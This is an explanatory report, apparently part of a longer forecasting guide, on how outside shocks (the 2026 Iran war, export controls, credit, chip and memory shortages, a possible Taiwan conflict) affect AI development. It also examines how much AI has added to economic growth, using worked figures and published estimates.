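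**Population ageing.** Everyone who will be over 65 in 2051 is already alive, so stopping AI progress would probably have little effect on how many of them there are. The evidence on robots suggests that a shortage of younger workers will encourage automation, at least of physical work. If AI led to medical advances that greatly lengthened people's lives, ageing and AI would each affect the other.

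Average temperatures in 2031 will depend mainly on past emissions and natural variation. By 2051, AI could have raised emissions by using more electricity or lowered them by helping to develop cleaner technology, and it's unclear which effect would be larger. Heat and drought could make some data centres more expensive to cool, but developers could build elsewhere. But climate policy, such as a carbon tax, could change electricity prices, and so the cost of AI, within a few years.

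**Nuclear arsenals.** A 10% increase in warheads would have almost no effect on AI progress. A nuclear war would have a huge effect, but the size of an arsenal and its use need separate forecasts. New weapons take years to design and build, so further AI progress has little time to change the totals by 2031. Over 25 years, states might build more weapons if AI made it easier to find their submarines and mobile missile launchers.

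### Why causes are hard to rank

AI can depend on credit, chips or politics and still matter more than any of them. Suppose that transformative AI could arrive at any time within a 20-year range, and that its arrival date will largely determine world output in 2051. If plausible changes in credit would move that date by only two years, knowing the future of credit would improve the output forecast far less than knowing when AI will arrive, even though credit affects AI. A trend that affects AI can matter as much as AI if it could plausibly prevent AI or delay it by decades, or if it also has large effects of its own. A great-power war, for example, could do both.

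It's also tempting to ask what percentage of AI progress comes from each cause. When two trends feed each other, that question has no single answer. Let A be AI progress over ten years and C the growth in chip supply, both in arbitrary units, and suppose that

A = 10 + 0.5 × C

C = 10 + 0.8 × A

In a hypothetical example, AI progresses by 10 units for reasons unrelated to chips, plus half a unit for each unit of growth in chip supply. Chip supply grows by 10 units for reasons unrelated to AI, plus 0.8 units for each unit of AI progress. Both relationships hold when AI progresses by 25 units and chip supply grows by 30. How much chips contribute to AI progress depends on what the forecaster imagines removing.

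| Imagined world | AI progress | Reduction from 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply doesn't grow at all | 10 | 60% |
| Chip supply grows, but doesn't respond to AI | 15 | 40% |
| Chip supply grows only in response to AI | 16.7 | 33% |

By the method in the table's first row, AI also accounts for 67% of the growth in chip supply, since C would be 10 instead of 30 if A were zero. AI and chip supply can therefore each account for most of the other's growth. An investor who wants to know how a chip shortage would affect AI needs forecasts of AI with and without the shortage, and can't work out either from a percentage share.

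## How far war, trade controls and finance have changed AI development

The Iran war is the closest thing to an experiment on whether outside shocks affect AI development. It disrupted the fuel, raw materials, construction and investment that AI companies depend on. In the same year, the American government tightened its control of chips and models, and AI companies came to rely more on outside investors. If forces like these govern AI over short periods, their effects should have started to show in 2026.

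### Nine months of disruption

The United States and Israel began an air war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces, and on 4 March it declared the Strait of Hormuz closed. The strait is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before the war, it carried a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas shipments, as Ehab and Choukeir reported in *Iran and Oman reach accord on Strait of Hormuz, Revolutionary Guards say* (2026). The attacks in March stopped most of Qatar's helium production and damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain.

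A ceasefire on 8 April did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and from 13 April the US Navy blockaded Iranian ports. The American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June, and World Oil's *Hormuz reopens, but obstacles remain as oil markets seek path to normalcy* (2026) reported that oil and gas were moving again. Iran announced a new closure within days, and fighting resumed on 8 July. Oil exports eventually recovered faster than shipping. *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) reported that Gulf exports in October were 26% below their pre-war level, while in mid-November traffic through the strait was about 65% below normal and tankers were still being attacked.

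### What Epoch AI expected

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (10 April 2026) examined how AI would fare if the strait stayed closed for many more months. That is roughly what happened, apart from the short reopening in June, so we can check the forecast. The article, by a specialist in the economics of AI, rated the risk to each input separately.

| Input | Risk from a long war | Importance to AI |
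|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | Low | Critically high |
| Data centres in the United States | Low | High |
| Data centres in Europe and non-Gulf Asia | Medium | Medium |
| Data centres in the Gulf | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from the Gulf | High | Medium to high |

Gas prices had risen by about 70% in Europe and Asia. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea generate 30–40% of their electricity from gas, so their power prices could also rise a lot. American gas prices barely moved because the United States produces more gas than it uses and its export terminals were already at full capacity, so foreign buyers could not buy more of it.

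Chip factories use a lot of electricity, but their profits are so large that its price hardly matters. TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, yet Epoch AI estimated the cost at $3 billion, or under 3% of the company's revenue. More than half of TSMC's revenue is operating profit. With electricity rounded to 3% of revenue and profit to 50%, quadrupling the electricity price would cut profit to 41% of revenue, and the price would have to rise almost eighteenfold to eliminate it. By comparison, a factory that spends 20% of its revenue on electricity and keeps 5% as profit would start losing money if the price rose by more than 25%.

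TSMC could also pass the cost on to customers. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000, about half of it for making the chip.

High margins also help when an input runs short. Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers, and the Gulf supplied about a third of the world's helium. Chipmaking uses 24% of the world's supply, by one estimate that Epoch AI cites. The remaining two-thirds was nearly three times what chipmakers needed, so they could keep working as long as they outbid other buyers.

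Data centres were more exposed, though mainly those not yet built. An Nvidia H100 chip rents for over $15,000 a year and uses about $1,000 of electricity at American prices, so few owners would switch theirs off in an energy crisis. But a crisis that raised total costs by 10–20% could be enough to cancel a planned data centre with thin margins. Some of those projects might then move to the United States.

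In the Gulf, Iran had threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a huge data centre under construction for OpenAI. But Epoch AI doubted that the region would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres. It thought the loss of Gulf money might matter more, because oil income pays for the region's investments. Even so, Gulf investment in AI was tens of billions of dollars a year, while worldwide capital spending on AI might soon exceed $1 trillion. Epoch AI did not expect the war to be "a huge deal" for AI unless the fighting escalated dramatically.

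### The more alarming forecasts

Semafor's *Iran war exposes risks to the AI boom* (March 2026) was more pessimistic. It warned that Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers relied on fuel, helium, sulphur and bromine that passed through the strait. It also predicted that American gas would flow to Europe and Asia, which would raise power prices in the United States. Epoch AI's point that export terminals are full is a good reply to the gas prediction, at least until companies build more terminals.

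In April, the credit-rating agency Moody's warned about the supply of helium. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* treated the warning as evidence that physical shortages were already holding AI back. *The AI economy runs on helium* (Lichtenberg, 2026) called helium a $650 billion problem, using the amount that the largest cloud companies planned to spend on American AI infrastructure that year. Moody's correctly stressed that nothing can replace helium at scale in chipmaking, but this doesn't mean that chipmakers would be the ones to go without it.

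The shortage in Moody's own figures was also less alarming than the headlines. The world used about 170 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, and supply was about 184 million. Losing Qatar's 30% share would leave a shortfall of roughly 41 million a year. Lichtenberg mentions a new storage cavern in Texas that can hold over 85 million, enough, if full, to cover the shortfall for two years.

By the end of June, The Asia Group's *AI & Data Centers* (2026) had concluded that the helium scare was overstated in the near term, even though Taiwan had bought 69% of its helium from the Gulf. The consultancy worried more about small chip factories in Malaysia and Vietnam, which have thinner margins, and about gradually rising construction costs. Aluminium cost 20–30% more than a year earlier, and diesel and the sulphuric acid used in copper production had also become more expensive.

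### What had happened by late 2026

Epoch AI was right about chips. From April to June, when the strait was closed almost the whole time, TSMC's revenue was $40.2 billion, 33.7% more than a year before, and its net profit was 56% of revenue (TSMC, 2026). Over the first eight months of the year, its revenue in Taiwan dollars grew by 39.3%. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributed the company's record third-quarter profit to demand for AI. Higher prices may explain some of the revenue growth, so output may have grown less than revenue. TSMC also raised its planned investment for 2026 from $52–56 billion in January to as much as $64 billion by October, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC has record profit of NT$ 763 billion in the 3rd quarter* (2026). It would have had little reason to do so if it could not get enough gas or helium.

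The war changed where and how companies build data centres. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported in September that the UAE would probably split a planned 5-gigawatt campus into sites across the country, put some of them underground and add air defences. Work on the first gigawatt was continuing, with 200 megawatts due by the end of the year. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted six months after the attacks.

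Data centre construction in the United States was seriously delayed, but mostly by long waits for electrical equipment rather than by the war. The Asia Group cites an April Bloomberg report that about half of the US data centres planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, because transformers and switchgear can take three to five years to arrive. Developers waiting for such equipment in 2026 must have ordered it long before the war.

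The effect on Gulf funding is harder to judge. In March, the UAE and Saudi Arabia said they had no plans to change their investment strategies, but governments have reason to say that in a crisis. Their oil income must have fallen in the spring, when they could export only a little over 5 million barrels a day through pipelines that avoid the strait. By autumn, higher prices made up for much of the lost volume. An exporter that sells 26% less oil earns as much as before if the price is 35% higher. The November price of about $93 a barrel would be 35% higher if oil had cost $69 before the war.

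A complete withdrawal by Gulf investors would have had a limited effect on total AI spending. The $50 billion a year they were putting into AI equalled about 7% of the $725 billion that the largest cloud companies had announced for 2026. Losing it would have hurt young AI companies much more, since they can't pay for data centres out of existing profits.

The war is therefore good evidence that AI can withstand a severe energy shock for most of a year. It is weaker evidence about AI progress over several years, because a data centre cancelled in 2026 might not have trained a model until 2028. Nobody can observe how fast TSMC would have grown without the war.

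### Export controls and who leads

Governments can also influence AI development deliberately. American export controls limit China's access to advanced AI chips, but Chinese developers had been able to rent them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). If Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, lost all access to these chips, it would expect the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) in The Business Times.

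Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases would matter a lot for a forecast of China's position. Suppose each new Moonshot model is three months behind the best American one when it comes out. With six months between releases, Moonshot's newest model is nine months behind just before its successor arrives. With a year between releases, it is 15 months behind. The best American model is equally good in both cases, so a forecast of when AI will first be able to do some task hardly changes.

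Export controls could speed up the leaders. While demand for advanced chips exceeds supply, a chip that a Chinese company can't rent goes to someone else, and the world's total computing power stays the same. If chips were plentiful, the controls would leave some unsold and reduce the total. Over longer periods, they could push China to build more chip factories of its own, or leave American companies with less competition and less reason to hurry. Rivalry could therefore speed up or slow down AI development worldwide, but its effect on how countries rank is clearer.

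The American government has also restricted finished models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this episode and also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government showed that it could take a leading model off the market at short notice. A nineteen-day delay is trivial in a forecast for 2031, but a longer withdrawal could cut off the revenue that funds a company's next model.

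### Capital and memory chips

AI companies once paid for most of their construction out of their own profits. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found in 2026 that investment in data centres had become too big for companies to fund this way and would need large sums from capital markets. How fast companies build will therefore depend on interest rates, the state of the economy and whether investors still expect AI to be profitable.

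An invented example shows how far spending on AI depends on investors. A company earns $100 billion in cash from its business and spends $90 billion of it on data centres and chips, about the share that The Asia Group gives for the five largest technology companies. It wants to spend 75% more next year, or $157.5 billion. If its earnings grow by 20%, it has $120 billion and must raise the other $37.5 billion from investors. If a credit squeeze prevents that, it can still increase its spending by a third. Small cloud companies and AI developers with little profit would have to cut back much further.

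An oil shock can affect AI through credit, even if every chip factory gets all the gas and helium it needs. The Asia Group reported that central banks, which had seemed likely to cut interest rates in 2026, might have to raise them because the war had pushed up inflation. It warned that even modestly higher borrowing costs could make investors reconsider hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of data centres. It also thought that AI spending had cushioned the world economy against the war, so a fall in that spending would make a downturn worse.

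Money can't quickly remove every limit on AI development. AI chips need *high-bandwidth memory* to supply data as fast as they can process it. The IEA reported that a shortage had developed within six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027. BlackRock portfolio managers quoted by Axios said that prices of microelectronic components had risen 17-fold in a year, and blamed exponential growth in demand more than broken supply chains.

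A shortage like this determines which other shocks matter. Suppose that in one year there are enough processors for 12 million AI chips, enough memory for 10 million, and enough data-centre space and electricity for 11 million. Only 10 million chips can go into service. If a war in the Gulf removes 5% of the data-centre space, there is still room for 10.45 million chips, so the total stays at 10 million, but if an earthquake removes 5% of the memory, the total falls to 9.5 million. The Iran war mostly affected inputs other than the scarcest one, which may be another reason why it did so little damage to AI development.

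The tightest limit can change. The IEA also lists gas turbines, grid connections and trade restrictions on the minerals and batteries that data centres use, and notes that a few countries, notably China, dominate some of these supplies. Forecasters therefore need to know whether a material is scarce now and how long it would take to produce more, not only that AI depends on it.

### A 2023 estimate of the chance of derailment

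Well before these events, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chances of outside shocks delaying AI. Their forecasting contest entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, listed ten conditions for AI to be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They estimated the chance of each condition assuming the earlier ones were met. The table gives their chances of avoiding a derailment, meaning a delay that pushes such AI past 2043.

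| Possible cause of derailment | Chance of avoiding it, to 2043 | Chance of avoiding it, to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | 90% |
| War | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression | 95% | 98% |
| All four | 42% | 75% |

The last row is the product of the other four, so these causes together had a 58% chance of derailing AI by 2043. Including a fifth condition, a 90% chance that AI systems don't themselves lead people to slow down, would lower the 42% to 38%. The chances to 2100 are much better because AI would have decades to recover from a delay.

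Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed a 40% chance of a severe conflict by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a conflict would delay AI past 2043, giving a 30% chance of a delay from war. They relied on published forecasts but raised the result because they thought rivals might attack a country that was close to AGI. They also assumed a 10% chance of a depression over 20 years, with even odds that it would delay AI past 2043. They expected regulation because they thought AI would threaten jobs and national security, forcing governments to act. The events of June 2026 fit that expectation, although a 19-day withdrawal is far from derailing AI development.

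Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their conclusion mainly on technical and industrial obstacles rather than outside shocks. The five technical and industrial conditions, such as cheap enough computing and good robots, had a joint chance of only 1.1%, and adding possible derailments lowered it to 0.4%. The technical estimates have aged badly in at least one respect. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that early AI would greatly speed up progress, but AI now does a growing share of AI research. As they recommended, a forecaster who expects advanced AI sooner should also reduce the chances of derailment. At a constant rate, a 40% chance of severe war over 20 years is a 12% chance over five.

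One critic objected that the method counts only the harm a war could do to AI progress. A government at war might spend heavily on AI, relax its rules and give developers priority for chips and electricity. The critic roughly guessed that there was a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make it more likely that such AI arrives by 2043, and a higher chance if the war began by about 2030.

If a war that helps AI doubles its chance of success, the corrected estimate is that the risk of war would cut that chance by 22% instead of 30%. There is a 60% probability of no war, which leaves the chance unchanged. If there is a war (40%), the chance falls to zero in 75% of cases, stays the same in 5% and doubles in 20%. The average is 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.05 + 0.2 × 2) = 0.78 times the chance without war. The objection is right, but war would still be a net obstacle unless it helped AI much more often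 or by much more.

### A war over Taiwan

Disruption in Taiwan is a far greater danger to AI than disruption in the Gulf. TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, and Manara Magazine's *Silicon Casualties* argues that any disruption there would affect AI more than all other supply problems combined. The closing of Hormuz made some inputs more expensive, and TSMC's high margins allowed it to absorb the increase, but they would not help if its factories stopped working. Taiwan also imports its gas by sea, so a blockade could cut off the fuel for much of its electricity.

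If Chinese troops captured the factories, they probably could not keep them running. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who said the factories need constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software. Staff might also refuse to work, or one side might sabotage the plants. If the factories survived, their chips might go to Chinese buyers, which would change who leads in AI as well as how fast it advances.

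By the estimates given earlier, the computing power available for AI grows 2.5-fold a year, and rivals might need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. If no new AI chips appeared during that time, the world would end up with roughly 22% of the AI computing power it would otherwise have had. The true loss would be smaller, because existing data centres would keep running and other chipmakers would supply some chips. Researchers could also make up for part of the loss with better software.

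Forecasts of a conflict between China and Taiwan differ by a factor of about two. In July 2021, six superforecasters gave a median chance of 14% that fighting between the two would kill at least 100 people within five years, or about 3% a year. Those five years ended without such a conflict. In May 2023, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Chinese invasion at 5% by 2025, 29% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Since no invasion had happened by 2025, their figures imply a 25% chance over the next five years, or nearly 6% a year. These forecasts all predate the Iran war. Manara Magazine suggests that the war made American security guarantees look less reliable in Asia, partly because the United States moved missile interceptors from South Korea to the Middle East, but it offers little evidence that this has changed China's plans.

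In the earlier example, a two-year delay lowered the chance that AI can do all remote work by 2031 from 30% to 18%. If a war over Taiwan would cause such a delay, a 14% chance of war makes the forecast 28.3%, and a 25% chance makes it 27%. Ignoring the risk of war would make the forecast too high by only two or three percentage points, but if a war began, the forecaster would have to lower it by 12 points at once.

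## How much AI changes economic growth

The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, then raised the figure to 4.3% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the revision to AI construction, software and consumer spending. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported from the first estimate that investment in information-processing equipment, which includes servers, rose at an annual rate of 37.4%.

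An annual rate shows how much something would grow if one quarter's pace lasted a year. In the quarter itself, the economy grew by about 1.1% and equipment investment by about 8%. Economists' estimates of AI's share of recent growth range from almost none to three-quarters.

### What AI investment adds to GDP

A spending category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, put spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about 2.5% of American GDP, or $840 billion a year. If all this spending grew at 37.4%, it would add about 0.9 percentage points to GDP growth.

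But GDP counts only what people produce inside the country. If a company pays $40,000 for a server made in Taiwan, American investment rises by $40,000, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract, so GDP stays the same. If American electricians charge $5,000 to install the server, GDP rises by $5,000. Furman assumes that imports make up 75% of data-centre spending above its earlier trend. On that assumption, the 0.9 points would shrink to about 0.2.

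Much of the disagreement about AI's contribution comes from how economists treat these imports. In Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, Torsten Slok, the investment firm's chief economist, gave one of the higher estimates. He attributed 1.3 percentage points of growth over three quarters to AI investment, out of a total of about 2%. Fortune (2026) quoted an even higher figure, 75% of growth in the first quarter of 2026, from David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI.

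*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) estimates AI's contribution to growth by adding up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting net imports of computers and parts. By this measure, AI contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth rate in the first quarter of 2026, or about a third (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). The consultancy Oxford Economics also estimates about a third (PYMNTS, *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth*, 2026).

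The economist Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted (*Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*, on his blog Econbrowser, 2026).

| Estimate | Period | AI's contribution | Total growth | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Three quarters | 1.3 points | About 2% in total | 65% |
| Soto and colleagues, before imports | First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points | 2.1% a year | 56% |
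| Soto and colleagues, after imports | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 points | 2.1% a year | 35% |
| Econbrowser, after imports | Third quarter of 2026 | About zero | 4.3% a year | About zero |

Slok probably didn't subtract imports, because his share is fairly close to Soto and colleagues' share before subtracting imports, although the periods differ. The gap between the last two rows may partly come from exports, because Soto and colleagues subtracted net imports (imports minus exports), whereas Chinn subtracted all imports. Charts in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (2026), based on calculations by Federal Reserve staff, show imports reaching almost 100% of high-tech equipment by 2025, but only about 60% after subtracting exports. Using the net figure makes sense if American companies send parts abroad for assembly into servers that then come back, because some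 of each server's value is American.

AI's percentage share of growth can also be misleading when growth is low. Soto and colleagues estimated that AI contributed 0.14 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025, after subtracting imports. The economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.2%, so AI's share was about 70%. In a quarter with 4.3% growth, the same contribution would be about 3% of growth. AI investment alone contributed 0.75 points, nearly four times total growth, but net imports of AI equipment subtracted 0.61 points.

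### What growth would have been without the boom

In September 2025, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that, excluding information-processing equipment and software, American GDP grew at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of that year. Fortune (2025) reported the figure as a sign of how much growth depended on data centres. But Furman had added that the economy would probably still have grown without the AI boom, partly because interest rates would have been lower (quoted in Hill, 2025, *Data center investment drives US economy growth*).

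His calculation was an accounting contribution, which divides up the growth that happened. A counterfactual effect is the difference between that growth and the growth that would have happened without AI. If a thousand electricians wire an AI data centre, and 800 of them would otherwise have wired houses, the accounting contribution includes the work of all thousand, but the counterfactual effect is only the work of the other 200. Fogel faced the same problem when he imagined America without railroads.

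In November 2026, Furman estimated how much the data-centre boom had raised US GDP, using FRB/US, a model that Federal Reserve staff have used since 1996. He compared a simulation that included the boom with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the boom had increased that spending by 1.3% of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Imported equipment made up about one percentage point of that 1.3%. The model also assumes that the Federal Reserve raises interest rates as demand grows, which reduces other spending.

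When Furman included the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom, he estimated that GDP was about 0.6% higher and unemployment 0.3 points lower. The boom began in mid-2024, so even this larger effect averages less than 0.3 points of growth a year, far below Slok's 1.3 points in three quarters. Furman calls his estimate the result of one model, not the definitive truth, and the estimate leaves out any productivity gains from using AI.

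Share prices affect growth because people spend more when their investments rise in value. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), Chinn cites an estimate that Americans spend an extra 2.7 cents for each dollar they gain in shares, which would explain about half of the 2% growth in their spending in 2025. At that rate, a $3 trillion fall in share prices would reduce spending by $81 billion, or about 0.2% of GDP. Chinn doesn't think this would be enough to make the economy shrink, but says a disorderly fall could also make people and companies more cautious.

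In Furman's model, losing both the data-centre boom and the AI stock gains would lower growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. A forecast of American growth in 2027 therefore depends on whether AI investment continues, even if AI has no effect on productivity that year. But a fall of half a point would not by itself cause a recession.

### Whether AI spending crowds out housing

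When an economy is near full employment, building data centres takes some workers and materials away from other projects. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) describes businesses in several parts of the country that can't find construction workers, though he says deportations have made the shortage worse. Prices of computers and related equipment had fallen for decades before the boom, but in the third quarter they rose at an annual rate of 13.1%.

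Other kinds of investment have fallen. By Furman's figures, construction spending over the past year, adjusted for costs, fell by 22% for factories and 13% for both offices and warehouses. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. This fall of 0.7% of GDP is more than twice the roughly 0.3% of GDP that the boom added in spending on American products. If AI caused half of the fall, that loss would have cancelled most or all of the boom's direct gain. But companies may need fewer offices because more people work from home, and the fall in factory building could also have other causes.

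The most common example of crowding out is housing. Residential investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, and *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) blamed data centres for squeezing out home building. Data centres could do this by drawing workers away from home building or by raising interest rates. When technology companies borrow heavily, they compete with other borrowers for the same savings, which can raise interest rates for everyone, including home buyers.

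The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds rose by about one percentage point over the year to October. Baker says the generally accepted view is that AI spending caused most of the rise, but he isn't sure he agrees. The rate may instead have risen because investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep short-term rates higher in the near future. These explanations overlap, because AI spending could be one reason the Federal Reserve keeps rates high. The Iran war, which raised inflation, is another.

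The recent rise in mortgage rates also came too late to explain the earlier declines in housing construction. Baker reports that rates rose by more than a point in a year, mostly in the last two months, but construction had fallen in six of the last seven quarters. As Baker expects, the higher rates will probably reduce construction in the coming months.

### Acemoglu's formula

Building data centres raises GDP while the building lasts. For AI to raise growth over decades, it has to make people and companies more productive. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that this effect was still small in the United States but likely to become large and lasting. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly because of factors that predate the wide use of generative AI.

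Some of the growth from AI may be missing from the statistics. A paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI values the output of the American AI economy at about $250 billion in 2025, under 1% of GDP, and estimates that this output, adjusted for quality, is growing by 2,600% a year, or 27-fold. But a customer who gets 27 times as much AI for the same money is not 27 times better off, so it's unclear how much of this growth GDP should include.

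Daron Acemoglu published the best-known low estimate of AI's long-term effect in 2024, before AI could complete day-long tasks on its own. He relied on *Hulten's theorem*, which holds that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total output in proportion to that part's share of spending. If drivers' wages are 1% of all costs and a new technology saves a quarter of them, output can rise by about 0.25%. For AI, the formula is

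productivity gain = E × P × S × L.

Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists Acemoglu's values for the first three inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which reuses Acemoglu's method, gives the fourth.

- E is the share of tasks that AI could help with or take over, 19.9%.
- P is the share of those tasks for which companies will find AI profitable within ten years, 23%.
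- S is the average saving in labour costs on each such task, 27%.
- L is labour's share of the cost of the tasks, 57%.

Multiplying these gives 0.70% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year. Acemoglu's published ten-year figure is 0.71%. He thought the true figure would be below 0.53%, because AI would move from easy tasks to ones that depend more on context. The table shows the result of changing one input at a time. All the alternative values except the 64% are invented.

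| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Gain over ten years | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| Companies find AI profitable for every task it can help with (P = 100%) | 3.1% | 0.3 points |
| AI can help with 60% of tasks (E = 60%) | 2.1% | 0.2 points |
| AI saves 64% of labour costs (S = 64%) | 1.7% | 0.2 points |
| All three changes | 22% | 2.0 points |
| AI does every task for free (E, P and S all 100%) | 57% | 4.6 points |

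Of the three single changes, changing P has the largest effect. Acemoglu's low result therefore depends heavily on the judgement that companies will not find AI worth using for most of the tasks it could do. That judgement is about cost and adoption as well as what AI can do, and it could prove wrong if prices fall or systems become more reliable.

The 64% figure comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, which measured how AI affected consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Each further year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed by 8%. From this, the paper projected a 175.1% rise in productivity on tasks that use AI and assumed that companies would use it wherever it could help. It multiplied 19.9%, 175.1% and 57% to get a gain of about 20% over ten years, 28 times Acemoglu's. But if people work 2.75 times as fast, a task takes 64% less labour, not 175% less.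 With 64% as the saving, the gain is about 7%, still ten times Acemoglu's.

The last row of the table shows that even if AI did everything people now do at no cost, the formula would give a gain of only 57%, whatever the other inputs. This is equivalent to saving the economy's whole wage bill once, with no further change. (Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, so the last two rows are rough.) The formula leaves out new products and faster research and, unlike Davidson's model, doesn't allow extra output to pay for more AI workers. It therefore can't be used to judge whether growth could exceed 30%.

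### Forecasts from 0.07 to 30 points

Cunningham collected fourteen forecasts, published between 2023 and 2025, of how much AI would add to annual growth. They range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30 points. Some of the gap comes from different inputs. The Penn Wharton Budget Model put the share of tasks worth automating at 23%, as Acemoglu did, and got 0.15 points. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got a median of 0.68 points, almost ten times his result. Goldman Sachs estimated 1.5 points, assuming that companies adopt AI widely.

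The largest forecasts come from models in which machines can replace human labour throughout the economy. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found that full automation within 20 years would raise growth to about 18% a year, while wages would eventually fall by about 85%. Epoch AI's GATE model, in which growth also funds more computing power, produced 30% growth by 2035 with its standard settings. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he didn't expect growth like that in the United States within ten years.

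Surveyed economists expect much less. In the survey that Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026, the median forecast of 2.5% a year was well above the typical long-run baseline of 1.7%. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes their summary of what experts expected by 2050 if AI advanced extremely quickly before 2030:

- GDP growth of 3.5% a year
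- 55% of adults working or looking for work, with about 10 million fewer jobs than otherwise
- 80% of wealth in the hands of the richest 10%, the highest share since 1939

In this scenario, AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030, which is close to the level at which growth takes off in Davidson's model. Yet the experts forecast 3.5% growth rather than 30%. They may expect slow adoption or physical bottlenecks to limit growth, or they may have been reluctant to forecast anything far outside modern experience. Better AI alone would not show whether the experts or Davidson are right, because both already assume it.

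Even 3.5% annual growth would matter a great deal to a long-term forecast. After 25 years of it, an economy would be 55% larger than if it had grown by 1.7% a year. After five years, it would be 9% larger. Someone forecasting American tax revenue or military spending for 2051 therefore can't ignore AI just because explosive growth is unlikely.

### What interest rates reveal about investors' expectations

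In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using *real interest rates*, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation, to find out whether investors expected transformative AI. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and some will borrow to spend part of that wealth early. People who expect a catastrophe to kill them also have little reason to save. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings.

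A standard equation expresses this as

r = ρ + θ × g + x.

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ is impatience, or how much people prefer spending now to spending later.
- g is the expected growth of spending per person.
- θ is how strongly people want their spending to stay steady over time.
- x is the chance each year of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

If θ is 1, increasing expected growth from 2% to 10% raises the real interest rate by eight percentage points, and a 1% annual chance of catastrophe raises it by one more point. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth can raise future profits while higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

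Chow and colleagues compared countries and found that long-term real interest rates tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth, as the theory implies. Because real rates were low in early 2023, they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI to arrive soon, whether it brought great wealth or catastrophe.

How much this rules out depends on how sure investors would have to be before interest rates moved. Suppose a bond pays $100 in T years, after inflation, and its buyers have a chance p of being dead by then or so rich that $100 means almost nothing to them. They will pay only 1 − p times what they otherwise would, which raises the bond's annual interest rate by −ln(1 − p) / T.

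| Chance of great wealth or catastrophe before the bond pays | Rise in a 10-year rate | Rise in a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

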